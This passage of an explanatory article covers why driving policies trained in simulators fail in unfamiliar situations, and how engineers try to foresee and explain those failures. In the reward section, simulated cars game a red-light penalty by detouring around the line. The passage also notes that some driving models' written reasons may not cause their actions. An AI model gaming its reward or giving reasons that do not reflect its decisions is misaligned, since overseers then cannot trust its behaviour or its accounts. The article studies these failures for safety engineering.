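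The Tartu policy also stopped halfway through some tight turns in CARLA even though it had room to finish them. Sisask and colleagues suspect that such turns lay outside its training distribution.

Simulated road users need realistic physics too. According to *SHRED* (2026), Gigaflow moves cars, cyclists and pedestrians with the same bicycle model, in which nothing can step sideways or turn on the spot. A policy trained only with such pedestrians has never encountered one who suddenly steps back onto the kerb. *SHRED* instead gives each type of road user its own dynamics and rewards.

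Appearance matters for policies that drive from camera images. Rowe and colleagues trained one in a world of plain boxes and lines, which can't show debris, weather or lighting. They retrained its perception part on real images, partly by making each image produce the same internal features as a box-world drawing of the same scene. On HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes, the policy scored 33.2. Without the feature matching, it scored 18.5, although the planning part was identical. The planning part had learned to drive only from the kind of features it received in training.

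Small errors in the simulator matter more as the policy improves. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that rare software bugs came to account for most of the remaining collisions and departures from the road. Some departures occurred at gaps less than a millimetre wide in the digital road surface.

### Simulated drivers who behave unlike people

A policy trained by self-play has encountered only drivers that learned alongside it. To test how much this matters, Distelzweig and colleagues trained policies of about 614,000 weights for 100 billion agent steps, or roughly 320 years of driving. Each step moves one car forward by a tenth of a second. One policy was rewarded simply for reaching its goal without colliding or leaving the road, while the other's reward also covered factors such as comfort and lane position.

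They tested saved versions of both policies on 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings, with merges, blocked lanes and turns across traffic. The other cars were driven by self-play policies in one set of tests and by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) in the other. IDM is a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its desired speed and the gap to the car ahead.

With the simple reward, the policy's at-fault collision rate stayed close to zero throughout training when it drove among copies of itself. Against IDM traffic, the rate was about ten times as high and did not fall steadily during training. The gap was even wider with the more complex reward. Distelzweig and colleagues describe IDM cars as predictable and cooperative, so the policy was failing with unfamiliar drivers rather than reckless ones.

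Traffic made up of copies may also be easier for any planner. Two rule-based planners and one trained on human driving each scored 5 to 6 points higher out of 100 among the self-play cars than among IDM cars. The simple-reward policy gained almost 13 points, from 46.7 to 59.5. Easier traffic could therefore explain some of that gain, but probably not all of it. The policy did worst among replayed human drivers, scoring 38.8, though replayed cars can't react to it.

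Sisask and colleagues saw this dependence in individual cases. In CARLA, their policy sometimes pulled out to overtake while another car was coming towards it. Both cars braked in time, but neither made room for the other, so they stayed stuck. In one set of CARLA tests, the policy was involved in 15 collisions with other vehicles. Three happened while it was overtaking in the oncoming lane, and two because it failed to give way at a four-way stop. At least five of the others were hard to blame on the policy, including one in which the cars were already touching when the test began.

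Training on recorded human traffic creates the opposite dependence. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies directly against replayed human drivers. These policies had at-fault collisions in 0.2–0.3% of runs in that traffic, but in 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves.

### When the reward is wrong

In the Tartu simulator, a traffic light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car loses reward for crossing the line while it is red. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars swerved into that lane, drove around the end of the line and entered the junction without a penalty. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high return in a way its designers did not intend.

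Sisask and colleagues examined 110 red-light violations in CARLA and found this detour in about 16% of them. They attribute the other 84% to a difference in rules between CARLA and the training simulator. CARLA records a violation if the light turns red before the car is fully inside the junction, even if the car has already crossed the stop line, whereas the training simulator penalized only touching the line while the light was red.

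A calculation shows why the detour is hard to train away. Suppose crossing the junction earns 10, driving over the red line costs 5 immediately, and rewards are discounted by 0.95 per second:

| Option | Time to cross | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Drive over the red line | 3 seconds | 0.95³ × 10 − 5 ≈ 3.6 |
| Wait for green | 12 seconds | 0.95¹² × 10 ≈ 5.4 |
| Go around the line | 4 seconds | 0.95⁴ × 10 ≈ 8.1 |

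The detour is the best choice under this reward, so more simulated driving only lowers the policy's uncertainty about it. If ten networks learn from the same reward, they should all value the detour at about 8.1. The variance between them would be close to zero, so the ensemble would show almost no model uncertainty about an illegal and dangerous manoeuvre.

A policy can also fail to learn a rule that its reward leaves out. The map of Tartu stores stop signs and give-way signs as one category. Because give-way signs are much more common there, Sisask and colleagues did not penalize cars for driving through either. They later watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62%, the car had nobody to give way to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the proper place. In the other 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy had mostly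 learned to avoid collisions, which its reward covered, but not to obey the sign.

The policy was similarly inconsistent with pedestrians, and its reward included no term for giving way to them. It stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it drove over the crossing in front of them 15% of the time.

Discounting can make a policy hurry even when the reward is for the right goal, because rewards count for less the later they arrive. Cornelisse and colleagues found that their plain self-play policy finished its journeys in 38 steps on average, while a version that also learned from human driving took 64.

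A fairly simple remedy for the traffic-light loophole is to penalize cars for driving through the junction on red, whichever lane they use. Giving way is harder to specify. Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has given way at a line, so they suggest learning this behaviour from human drivers.

Not every policy will use a loophole. As far as Sisask and colleagues know, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights and their penalty in much the same way as their simulator did. Yet on one CARLA benchmark, their policy ran red lights more than a hundred times as often as Gigaflow's. If both simulators penalized the same thing, the difference in rules can't easily explain this, and Sisask and colleagues offer no explanation.

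### What scale repaired

Gigaflow is the best evidence that self-play can overcome many of these problems. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used no human driving data. They placed up to 150 road users in each simulated world, on randomly distorted versions of eight maps, and gave each one its own mixture of rewards, so that some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. Each road user received its own reward settings as input but not those of the others, so the policy could not rely on others to cooperate. The 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

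Without further training, the policy beat the previous best results on three benchmarks. On nuPlan, built from recorded city driving, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blamed all 15 on faulty starting positions, sensor noise or other road users. On Waymax, built from Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. They judged five of these to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Both benchmarks use variants of IDM traffic, the kind that caused trouble for Distelzweig and colleagues' policies.

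Gigaflow's score of 93.8 on nuPlan is only slightly higher than a rule-based planner's 92.1, and Distelzweig and colleagues argue that lane following with collision checks is enough to do well on this test. In the Gigaflow study, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. This comparison needs care because the policy drove only among copies of itself, all set to prioritize safety, and with less random noise than in training.

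Several later studies used similar methods with less experience or with different rewards:

| Study | Simulated experience | Rewards | Human driving data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | 9,500 years | Varied | None | Collisions in 0.4% of Waymax scenarios |
| Sisask and colleagues | 57 years | Varied | None | Collisions in 2.2% of Waymax scenarios |
| Distelzweig and colleagues | About 320 years | Fixed | None | About ten times as many at-fault collisions with IDM traffic as with copies |
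| Cornelisse and colleagues | 63 years | Fixed | 30 minutes | At-fault collisions in 0.7% of runs with replayed human traffic |

Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's varied rewards with narrowing the gap between familiar and unfamiliar traffic. Varied rewards weren't enough for Sisask and colleagues, whose network was about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. Experience alone wasn't enough either, since a network of a different design that they trained on 630 years of driving collided in 4.3% of Waymax scenarios. The studies differ in maps, networks and rewards as well as scale, so they can't show how much each factor contributed.

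More training clearly improved skills that the policy could practise in the simulator, such as merging from a blocked lane. With a fixed reward, 100 billion steps did not prepare a policy for drivers unlike itself. More steps also can't add a construction zone that the simulator lacks or extend a stop line across the oncoming lane. Fixing these failures requires changing the simulator or the reward.

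Human driving data offers an easier way to correct conventions that human drivers don't share. Cornelisse and colleagues tested policies among replayed human traffic in 10,000 scenes held out of training. Self-play alone led to at-fault collisions in 2.1% of runs. Adding 10 minutes of human data reduced this to 1.4%, and 30 minutes to 0.7%, but 30 hours brought no further improvement. Collisions also became less severe. The share with a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, above which serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23% to 2%. However, the policy with 30 minutes of data left the road in 1.4% of runs, up from 0.6%, so its overall success rate stayed at about 97%.

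*SPACeR* (2025) calls divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads, so it rewards its policy for resembling a large model of human driving. Wu and colleagues compared that policy with their own, which they trained without human driving data, using varied rewards and rule-based road users. On a Waymo test of how realistically simulated cars behave, *SPACeR* scored 0.741, their policy 0.740 and plain self-play 0.710. A varied simulator can therefore produce some human-like behaviour without human examples. But even the best of several attempts by Wu and colleagues' policy strayed an average of 6.1 metres from the recorded human path, compared with 4.1 metres for *SPACeR*.

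Difficult interactions remain a problem even with human data. On the 200 hardest scenes that Cornelisse and colleagues could find, their policies had at-fault collisions in 2.1–2.8% of runs. In some of these collisions, a replayed car cut in so abruptly that avoiding it was almost physically impossible.

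## Why do gaps in learning cause sudden wrong decisions?

A gap in training becomes dangerous when the network gives a bad action a high value there. The car takes whichever action has the highest value, so it carries out the bad action as promptly as it would a good one.

### A value for every input

A value network returns one number per action for any input, whether or not training included anything similar, and it has no output for "unknown". Training corrects those numbers only for recorded experience. For other inputs, they depend on whatever shape the fitted function happens to take.

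van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, show this with simple curves. They fitted each curve to exact values at a few points and left out two neighbouring points. The stiffer curves missed even some of the points they had been given. A more flexible curve passed through all of those but had larger errors at the points left out. The data contained no noise, so a network can match its training data perfectly and still be badly wrong in the gaps.

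Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this *extrapolation error*, meaning that the network assigns unrealistic values to combinations of state and action missing from its data. They trained two programs on identical records of a simulated hopping robot. One controlled the robot while the records accumulated, and the other, which only learned from the records, did worse in every trial. In another test, a program learned from a million steps by an expert but soon chose actions the expert had not taken, because it had overestimated their values.

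The program in control had an advantage because it could test its own mistakes. When it overvalued an action, it took that action, got a poor return and lowered the estimate. A car with fixed weights can't do this on the road. It may take an overvalued action and crash, and its estimate will stay the same unless the developer retrains the network.

Practice in a simulator doesn't completely remove the problem either. *For SALE* (2023) describes the value of an untried action as "effectively a guess" and reports extrapolation error even in a program that kept collecting its own data.

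### How a wrong value changes the manoeuvre

Suppose a truck meets an unfamiliar situation in which stopping is truly worth 6 and going is worth −4. The network estimates 6.1 for "stop" and 6.4 for "go", so the truck goes. The estimate for "stop" is nearly right, while the one for "go" is 10.4 too high. Because 6.4 is an ordinary value for a safe crossing, the error can't be detected from that value alone.

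The estimates may change smoothly from one situation to the next, but a small change in the input can still switch the chosen action abruptly. If a crossing car were a metre closer, the estimate for "go" might be 6.0 instead of 6.4, and the truck would brake instead of going.

Any policy has to switch from "stop" to "go" somewhere, so switching is not a fault in itself. At the correct switching point the two actions are equally good, so a small error there does little harm. If "stop" is worth 6.0 and "go" 5.9, choosing "go" loses only 0.1 in value. Serious mistakes happen when the network selects a much worse action, which requires a large error in at least one value estimate. Such errors are most likely where training data is sparse.

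These errors barely change average scores. If the truck meets this situation once in 10,000 decisions, the error of 10.4 adds about 0.001 to the average error for "go". The wrong choice reduces the return by 10 points, which also lowers the average return by 0.001. In a test of 1,000 crossings whose returns have a standard deviation of 6, chance alone moves the average return by about 0.19. But at one decision per second, the truck would make this wrong decision roughly once every three hours of driving.

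### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Choosing the highest value also favours actions whose values the network has overestimated. Suppose three actions are all truly worth 5, and the network's errors are +0.8, −0.3 and −0.5. The errors average zero, but the truck picks the action estimated at 5.8.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. If all options have equal true values and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, the highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85s on average, and the highest of eight by 1.42s. Errors that are neither independent nor normal can have this effect too. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that, for m actions with equal true values, if the errors sum to zero and their mean square is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)).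 The bias is smaller when one action is clearly the best, because errors then seldom change which action has the highest estimate.

Unequal errors in the value estimates are dangerous because they can change which action ranks highest, whereas overestimating every action equally would leave the ranking the same. Suppose "stop" is worth 6 and "go" is worth 4. If the errors in both estimates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, about one network in 430 will rank "go" higher. Now suppose the truck has practised "stop" often and "go" rarely, so that the standard deviations are 0.1 for "stop" and 3 for "go". About one network in four will then rank "go" higher.

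During training, overestimates also spread to earlier states, because each target includes the highest estimated value in the next state. van Hasselt and colleagues, who call the result "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty", found that a standard deep Q-network consistently overestimated its returns in six Atari games. In two of them, its scores fell as the overestimation began.

Their remedy, Double DQN, uses the current network to choose the best next action and an older copy to value it. The two still share many errors, because one is a copy of the other. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) therefore trained two sets of value estimates on different batches of experience and used each set to value the actions selected with the other. This reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN in 47 of 57 Atari games. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem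 of Q-learning* (2026) surveys many other remedies and proposes a new one.

These methods reduce a bias, but they can't supply experience missing from the training data. The bias occurs in methods that choose the action with the highest estimated value. PPO adjusts action probabilities directly, so it avoids this source of error, but its network still has to extrapolate in unfamiliar situations.

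### How small errors compound

A policy can also fail without one large error, because small errors compound as they take the car into less and less familiar states.

For imitation learning, there is a classic limit on the damage. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, a study led by Mercedes-Benz, state it as:

J(expert) − J(policy) ≤ 2T²ε

Here J is the total return, T is the number of decisions in a drive, and ε is the policy's error per decision in states that the expert visited. The factor T² arises because an early mistake can spoil every decision after it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains this with a learner that never gets back on track after its first error. If that learner errs at a rate of once per 1,000 decisions, it spends an average of 4.9 steps of a 100-step drive off track and 18.8 steps of a 200-step drive, so doubling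 the length nearly quadruples the loss. A learner that recovered at once would lose only 0.1 and 0.2 steps, respectively.

The formula describes the worst case, and mistakes in most driving are easier to correct. A car that drifts 20 centimetres on a straight road can usually steer back. Still, a low error on recorded driving doesn't show much about what happens after a mistake. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) calls low error necessary but not sufficient evidence that a policy can drive.

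In a method called DAgger, an expert also labels the states that the learner reaches by itself. This lowers the limit to Tε, where ε now measures the error in the learner's own states. Trial-and-error training has a similar advantage because the policy practises in the states its own mistakes lead to. Canevaro and colleagues trained the same small network by imitation and by reinforcement learning, with the latter rewarding it for staying close to the recorded human's position and speed. On nuPlan with reactive traffic, imitation scored 32 out of 100 and reinforcement learning scored 87.

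They then added random errors to the steering and acceleration commands. Under strong noise, their policy still scored above 82. Diffusion Planner, a larger network trained by imitation, fell to nearly 40, even though half of its training samples showed a recovery from a disturbed position.

This robustness depends on practice in similar states. The nuPlan training data lacked one category of scene, the start of a left turn. In those scenes, Canevaro and colleagues' policy scored 74 with reactive traffic on the main test set, against 72 for Diffusion Planner, so most of its advantage disappeared. A different road can likewise lead to states that the simulator never produced, and a small ε in the simulator doesn't guarantee a small ε in those states. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) tested two imitation-learning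 planners that completed nearly every route in an ordinary simulated town. The planners succeeded in only 8% and 20% of runs through roundabouts, which their training had not included.

### A few degrees at a junction

It can take little to push a policy off course in a turn. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested end-to-end driving models on 269 turns in simulators that reconstruct real scenes. Most of the models had learned largely by imitation, so the results are only indirect evidence about policies trained by trial and error.

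Four of the models succeeded in 86–95% of their plans for turns when they planned from recorded human positions, but they passed only 9–68% of the turns when they drove themselves, even under a more lenient rule. They most often failed by leaving the road, not taking the turn or stalling, and seldom because of other cars. Models with the same overall benchmark score could also differ in how well they turned. Two models each scored 0.46 on HUGSIM, but one passed 51% of its turns and the other 68%.

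Gao and colleagues ran each HUGSIM turn from eight starts that differed slightly in position, heading or speed. For most models, 23–41% of turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others. The successful and failed runs looked much alike until the car entered the junction.

To find out what made the difference, they took turns that three models normally passed and moved the car slightly at the junction entry:

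| Change at the junction entry | Turns that then failed |
|---|---|
| Shifted 5 cm sideways | 1 of 176 |
| Rotated 4° in the harmful direction | 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44, depending on the model |
| Rotated 4° in the other direction | None |

The harmful direction was towards the inside of the turn for two models and towards the outside for the third, so an engineer who had studied one model could have guessed wrong about another.

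Rotating each failing plan by the car's heading error, typically 1–2° or less, also made about half of the failed turns succeed. Rotating the plans by the same angle in a random direction fixed almost none. The models were planning the right manoeuvre but correcting too little for their own heading errors.

More practice helped when it covered such errors. The team retrained part of a lane-keeping model, first on human recordings and then on corrections to its own driving. Its pass rate on one set of turns rose from 19% to 51% after the first stage and to 76% after the second. Practice at recovering from artificial pushes was less useful. A model trained with pushes recovered from 23 of 27, compared with 14 for a model trained equally long without them, but it did no better on turns without pushes.

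### Confusing correlation with cause

A network can also choose correctly throughout training for the wrong reason. In a classic example, a network learns to brake from recordings that show the road and the dashboard. The brake indicator is usually lit when the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when it sees the light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that the hazard causes both the braking and the light. A network that relies on the light will predict recorded braking well but may not start braking for a new hazard. Researchers call this mistake *causal confusion*.

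The car's own motion can be misleading in the same way. A car that is slowing down now will probably be slowing down a moment later, so its speed and acceleration predict what the driver will do without explaining why. Canevaro and colleagues trained networks with and without this information and tested them on nuPlan with replayed traffic:

| Network and training | Score without own-motion data | Score with own-motion data |
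|---|---|---|
| Small network, imitation | 54.9 | 53.6 |
| Transformer, imitation | 61.3 | 54.8 |
| Small network, reinforcement learning | 78.8 | 90.4 |

The information made imitation learning worse, though only slightly for the small network, but it made reinforcement learning much better. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that closed-loop training teaches the network how its motion and actions are really connected. A policy that keeps braking only because it is already braking will fall behind the recorded driver and lose reward.

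Other research suggests that networks may rely on such shortcuts instead of on images of the road. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that models can get competitive driving scores from the car's motion and navigation instructions alone. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites evidence that severely corrupting the camera images hardly changed some planners' plans, while changing the car's reported speed had a strong effect.

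Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, found similar shortcuts in a planner that received exact object positions, so faulty perception could not have caused them. The planner had learned from a rule-based driver in CARLA, where the same kind of construction site appeared repeatedly. When the researchers moved the site into the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. When they left the warning sign in the planner's lane but removed the traffic cones behind it, the planner drove straight at the sign. It had learned to avoid cones rather than obstacles in general, because both worked equally well in training.

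The planner, which had earlier set a record among learned planners on a standard CARLA benchmark, had also memorized the shape of the manoeuvre. When it started closer to the obstacle, it planned nearly the same gradual lane change and hit the obstacle.

Trial and error can reveal that a policy is reacting to a false cause only if the simulator sometimes shows that cause without the true one, or the true one without it. If every obstacle in training has cones behind it, a policy that reacts only to cones will get the full reward. Policies trained by trial and error can also ignore relevant traffic. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents cases in which researchers changed the predicted motion of surrounding cars, but reinforcement learning policies did not change lanes or speed up as expected. These are selected failures, so they don't show how common the problem is.

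### Why a high probability is not competence

A policy that outputs probabilities might seem to offer a warning, since an unsure policy could spread them evenly. But the probabilities come from a formula that works for any input. The network gives each action a score, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

P(action) = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all actions

Suppose the scores are 1 for "stop", 0 for "cruise" and 4 for "go". The probability of "go" is about 94%. If a more extreme input doubles every score, the probability rises to 99.7%, although the network may have even less experience with such inputs. The probability depends on how far one score exceeds the others, and extrapolation can enlarge that difference just as it can inflate a value.

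Training can also produce a high probability for an action that did better only than the alternatives the policy tried. The probability doesn't show whether an untried action would have been safer.

Filos and colleagues tested a related measure, an imitation planner's estimate of how likely a human driver would be to choose each plan. In 50 scenes that led to crashes, they checked the estimate four seconds before the crash. It did not identify the coming crashes, and the planner could judge a plan to be typical of human driving while heading for a crash. Disagreement among several networks was a more useful signal.

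### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

"Unpredictable" can describe three separate problems with a driving policy: its behaviour is random, nobody foresaw it, or nobody can explain it afterwards.

A policy with a 70% probability of stopping may stop on one run and go on the next in the same situation if the program draws its action at random. Developers can prevent this by always taking the most probable action. The truck that picks the highest-valued action will make the same choice every time given the same state and weights, though traffic and sensor noise can still make its journeys differ.

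A failure can be fully repeatable and still come as a surprise. Gao and colleagues got exactly the same result when they replayed a run without changing anything. *CRRL* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning policy that stalled and, after a recovery manoeuvre repositioned the car, repeated the actions that had caused the stall. Engineers could have foreseen such failures by running the policy in the states that trigger them, but there are too many states to try. Even if ten surrounding cars each had ten possible positions, ten speeds and ten headings, there would be 10³⁰ combinations.

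A failure can also remain unexplained after engineers have reproduced it. Gao and colleagues identified where the turns went wrong and which small rotation would fix many of them, but they could not determine what in the models made the corrections too small. The cone failure was easier to explain because removing the cones showed that the planner ignored the warning sign, so nobody had to inspect its weights. The same planner may therefore hit other obstacles that have no cones behind them.

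## Can engineers foresee failures by looking inside the network?

To foresee a failure, an engineer needs to know what produced a policy's decisions and be able to predict the next one from it. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it gives the real cause of a decision, not just a plausible one. A printout of every weight is faithful, but nobody can predict a manoeuvre from it. An unfaithful explanation can predict well for a while. The explanation "it avoids obstacles" fitted everything that Gerstenecker and colleagues' planner did in training, but stopped fitting once they removed the traffic cones. A faithful explanation would have mentioned the cones, and an engineer could then have foreseen the failure.

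### Making decisions pass through named concepts

MIT and the automated-driving company Motional tried to provide faithful explanations in a real car with the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, a 2024 preprint by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, described the method, and *Nature* published the study in September 2026.

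The car's planner learned from 80 hours of expert human driving by inverse reinforcement learning, rather than by trial and error in a simulator with penalties for collisions. It scores a trajectory by how closely the trajectory resembles human driving, not by expected return. Like Hoel and colleagues' truck, the car then takes the option with the highest score.

The planner receives a list of road users, a map and a route. It generates 146 candidate trajectories, and an encoder turns each one, together with the scene, into a set of numbers that has no obvious meaning. A final layer converts those numbers into a score. CW-Net replaces that layer with two new ones:

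Original planner: score = R(z)

CW-Net: score = R′(C(z))

Here z is the encoder's output for one trajectory. The classifier C turns z into scores for eight or ten named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The new final layer R′ computes the trajectory's score from the concept scores alone. The team trained C on labelled scenes, trained R′ to pick the same trajectory as the original planner, and left all other weights unchanged. The labelled data contained 130 million examples, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

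Kenny and colleagues report that adding the new layers changed the planner's driving by less than 1% in nuPlan simulations. Both versions avoided at-fault collisions in 90.9% of lane-following runs.

R′ receives only the concept scores, so they are a real cause of its choice. But the exact scores probably carry information that the concept names don't describe. CW-Net picked the same trajectory as the original planner in 94–95% of held-out cases, and a few yes-or-no labels could hardly separate 146 candidates that well. For example, a score of 72% for "close to another vehicle" might affect the decision partly through information that has little to do with closeness.

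### Three surprises on a closed course

The team tested the car on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel and the concept scores on a display. Tomov (2026) writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that Motional used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps, which made surprises more likely.

In one test, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up area. The driver thought the area was the cause, but the display showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. When the driver moved the car further from them, the score fell and the car set off. In the variant tested, the original planner drove and the classifier only ran alongside it, so the classifier's score could not have influenced the decision. The result supports the explanation that the parked cars caused the stops, though the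 move also changed the car's position relative to the pick-up area.

At another spot, the car braked beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked shortly before the stop, although no vehicle was there. The team removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place again. Kenny and colleagues measured the distance between the two runs' curves for speed and concept score. The distances were 1.12 and 1.6, compared with an average of more than 200 for randomly chosen events.

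In the third case, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed and began engaging self-driving mode at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit this one. Rule-based safeguards had overridden the planner and stopped the car.

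Anyone watching from the pavement would have counted these stops as successes. The display gave the driver reason to doubt them, but it could not show whether the planner had missed the cyclist or only the concept classifier had. The team needed the later analysis to find out.

### What the concept scores are worth

The detected concepts often did not match the actual road. In the preprint, precision averaged 23%, so fewer than a quarter of detections were correct. Recall averaged 77%, so the classifier found about three quarters of the cases it should have. The preprint also reports an average accuracy of 54%, but this is not the share of scenes classified correctly. The reported "accuracy" for each yes-or-no concept matches the average of its precision and recall.

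Precision and recall together give the number of false alarms for every 100 scenes in which a concept really applies:

| Concept | Precision | Recall | False alarms per 100 real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving slowly | 73% | 93% | About 34 |
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 20% | 89% | About 360 |
| Close to another vehicle | 10% | 81% | About 730 |
| Close to pedestrian | 3% | 84% | About 2,700 |
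| Close to cyclist | Under 0.5% | 42% | More than 8,000 |

Some of these figures are high because the concepts are rare. If only one scene in a thousand contains a cyclist, even a fairly good detector will produce many false alarms. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the validation results published with the *Nature* article also show classification errors.

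Low precision makes the display a poor guide to what is on the road, but not necessarily to why the car acted. If a false detection of a stopped vehicle makes the car brake, "approaching stopped vehicle" still correctly explains the braking.

However, low precision casts doubt on the concept's name. Most high scores occur when no stopped vehicle is present, so the score may have come to represent something broader, such as "places where people tend to brake". Removing the cone ruled out the cone as the explanation, but not this possibility. The difference matters for prediction because a driver who expects the car to detect stopped vehicles that aren't there would watch for different situations than one who expects it to brake at certain places. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can show that a scene resembles those labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", but not why.

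In a fourth test, which the team left out of its main results, the car braked for no visible reason while the stopped-vehicle concept was active, as it had beside the cone. This time the cause was the part of the planner that generates candidate trajectories, not the concept. The concept layer can only rank the candidates it receives, so if all of them are bad, its scores won't explain the manoeuvre.

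Poor concept scores can warn engineers about gaps in what a planner represents. The near-zero precision for cyclists, measured on stored data, suggested that the planner might not represent cyclists properly. Kenny and colleagues suggested that training had included too few cyclists or weighted them badly, whereas the later analysis pointed to missing inputs. Either way, an engineer could have acted on the warning before the car met a cyclist. But the warning depended on someone having listed "cyclist" as a concept, and a list of ten concepts that omits a police officer directing traffic gives no such warning about one.

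### Did the explanations help people?

For the preprint, Kenny and colleagues recruited 120 people online and showed them videos of the three events. One group saw the CW-Net explanation, and the other saw a generic statement that the car had learned from expert human driving. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken theory. The average rating was 3.37 with the CW-Net explanation and 5.46 with the generic statement.

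The explanations changed people's minds, but the result is weaker evidence that they helped people predict the car's behaviour. Someone who reads that the car detected a stopped vehicle will probably doubt that it braked for a cone, whether or not the explanation is right. The study originally included the fourth test, where the explanation also significantly reduced agreement with the driver's theory, even though the concept it named had not caused the braking. People had no way to tell that this explanation was less faithful than the others.

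The published article reports different studies, which come closer to testing whether people can predict the vehicle's behaviour. One involved nine Motional experts and 30 other people, and another analysed data from 99 participants. In the larger study, people who saw concepts predicted the vehicle's behaviour better than people who saw its speed and steering, including during surprising events. As The Rundown notes, a human was driving in the public-road recordings used for that study, and nobody has shown that the explanations reduce crashes. The project's web page calls CW-Net a proof of concept, tested on one type of planner, and says drivers needed time to interpret the percentages.

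This study did not test CW-Net on a driving policy trained by trial and error. CW-Net's predecessor did explain reinforcement learning programs, by comparing each decision with specific example situations. Labels might be easier to get for a simulated truck, because the simulator already has the position of every cyclist.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours each input according to its influence on a decision. For a network that drives from camera images, it might highlight a pedestrian or a patch of road. Some methods change each input slightly and measure the effect on the output, while others hide or delete part of the scene. Engineers can apply these methods to a trained network without retraining it.

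These methods can miss causes when any one of them would be enough to produce the same output. Suppose a network values "go" at −10 whenever any crossing car is within 20 metres, and two cars are 10 and 12 metres away. Moving either car by a metre, or deleting it, leaves the value at −10. The heat map would therefore mark both as irrelevant, although the truck is waiting because of them. Deleting both at once would reveal their influence, but with ten cars there are 1,023 combinations to test.

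Even an accurate saliency map shows where the influential inputs are but not how the network uses them. If a map highlights the cones at a construction site, the planner might avoid obstacles in general and use cones to find them, or it might avoid only cones. Engineers could distinguish these possibilities by testing the planner with the cones removed.

Heat maps can also exaggerate the importance of what they show. Software commonly rescales the colours so that the strongest influence appears brightest, however weak it is. A rescaled map would have bright spots even if the planner largely ignored its camera images. Heat maps are more useful for finding possible problems to test. If the map highlights the dashboard's brake light, an engineer can cover the light and run the test again to see whether the planner relies on it.

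### Simpler copies of the network

Engineers can also train a simpler policy to copy the network's choices, which is called *distillation*. The copy might be a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the nearest crossing car more than six seconds away?" If the tree is small enough to read, an engineer can follow the path to any decision and search for dangerous branches.

If the network continues to drive, the tree explains its decisions only where the two agree. Suppose they agree on 99% of a million decisions and differ on the other 10,000. If 100 of the million decisions come from unfamiliar situations, the tree could differ from the network on all 100 and the agreement would still be 99%. High average agreement is therefore weak evidence that the tree explains what the network does in unfamiliar situations, which worry engineers most.

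The alternative is to let the tree drive the car. Its explanations are then always faithful, because the questions in the tree determine the manoeuvre. But the tree is a new policy that needs its own tests, and it may drive worse than the network. It may also have copied the network's mistakes, although these should be easier to find in the tree.

CW-Net partly resembles this second option, because its new layers learned to copy the original planner and CW-Net then drove the car in the cone and cyclist tests. Its concept scores come from the planner that was driving, but they may not explain the original planner in the 5–6% of cases where the two chose differently. Most of the network is unchanged and remains as hard to interpret as before.

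### Reasons written in words

Some recent driving models write out a reason before they produce a trajectory, for example "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing". These vision-language-action models combine image processing, language and driving in one network. Their reasons are much easier to read than concept scores. However, *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some of these models produce the text and the trajectory from the same visual features, without making the trajectory depend on the text. To test whether the text influences the action, the survey recommends changing the text and checking whether the action changes appropriately.

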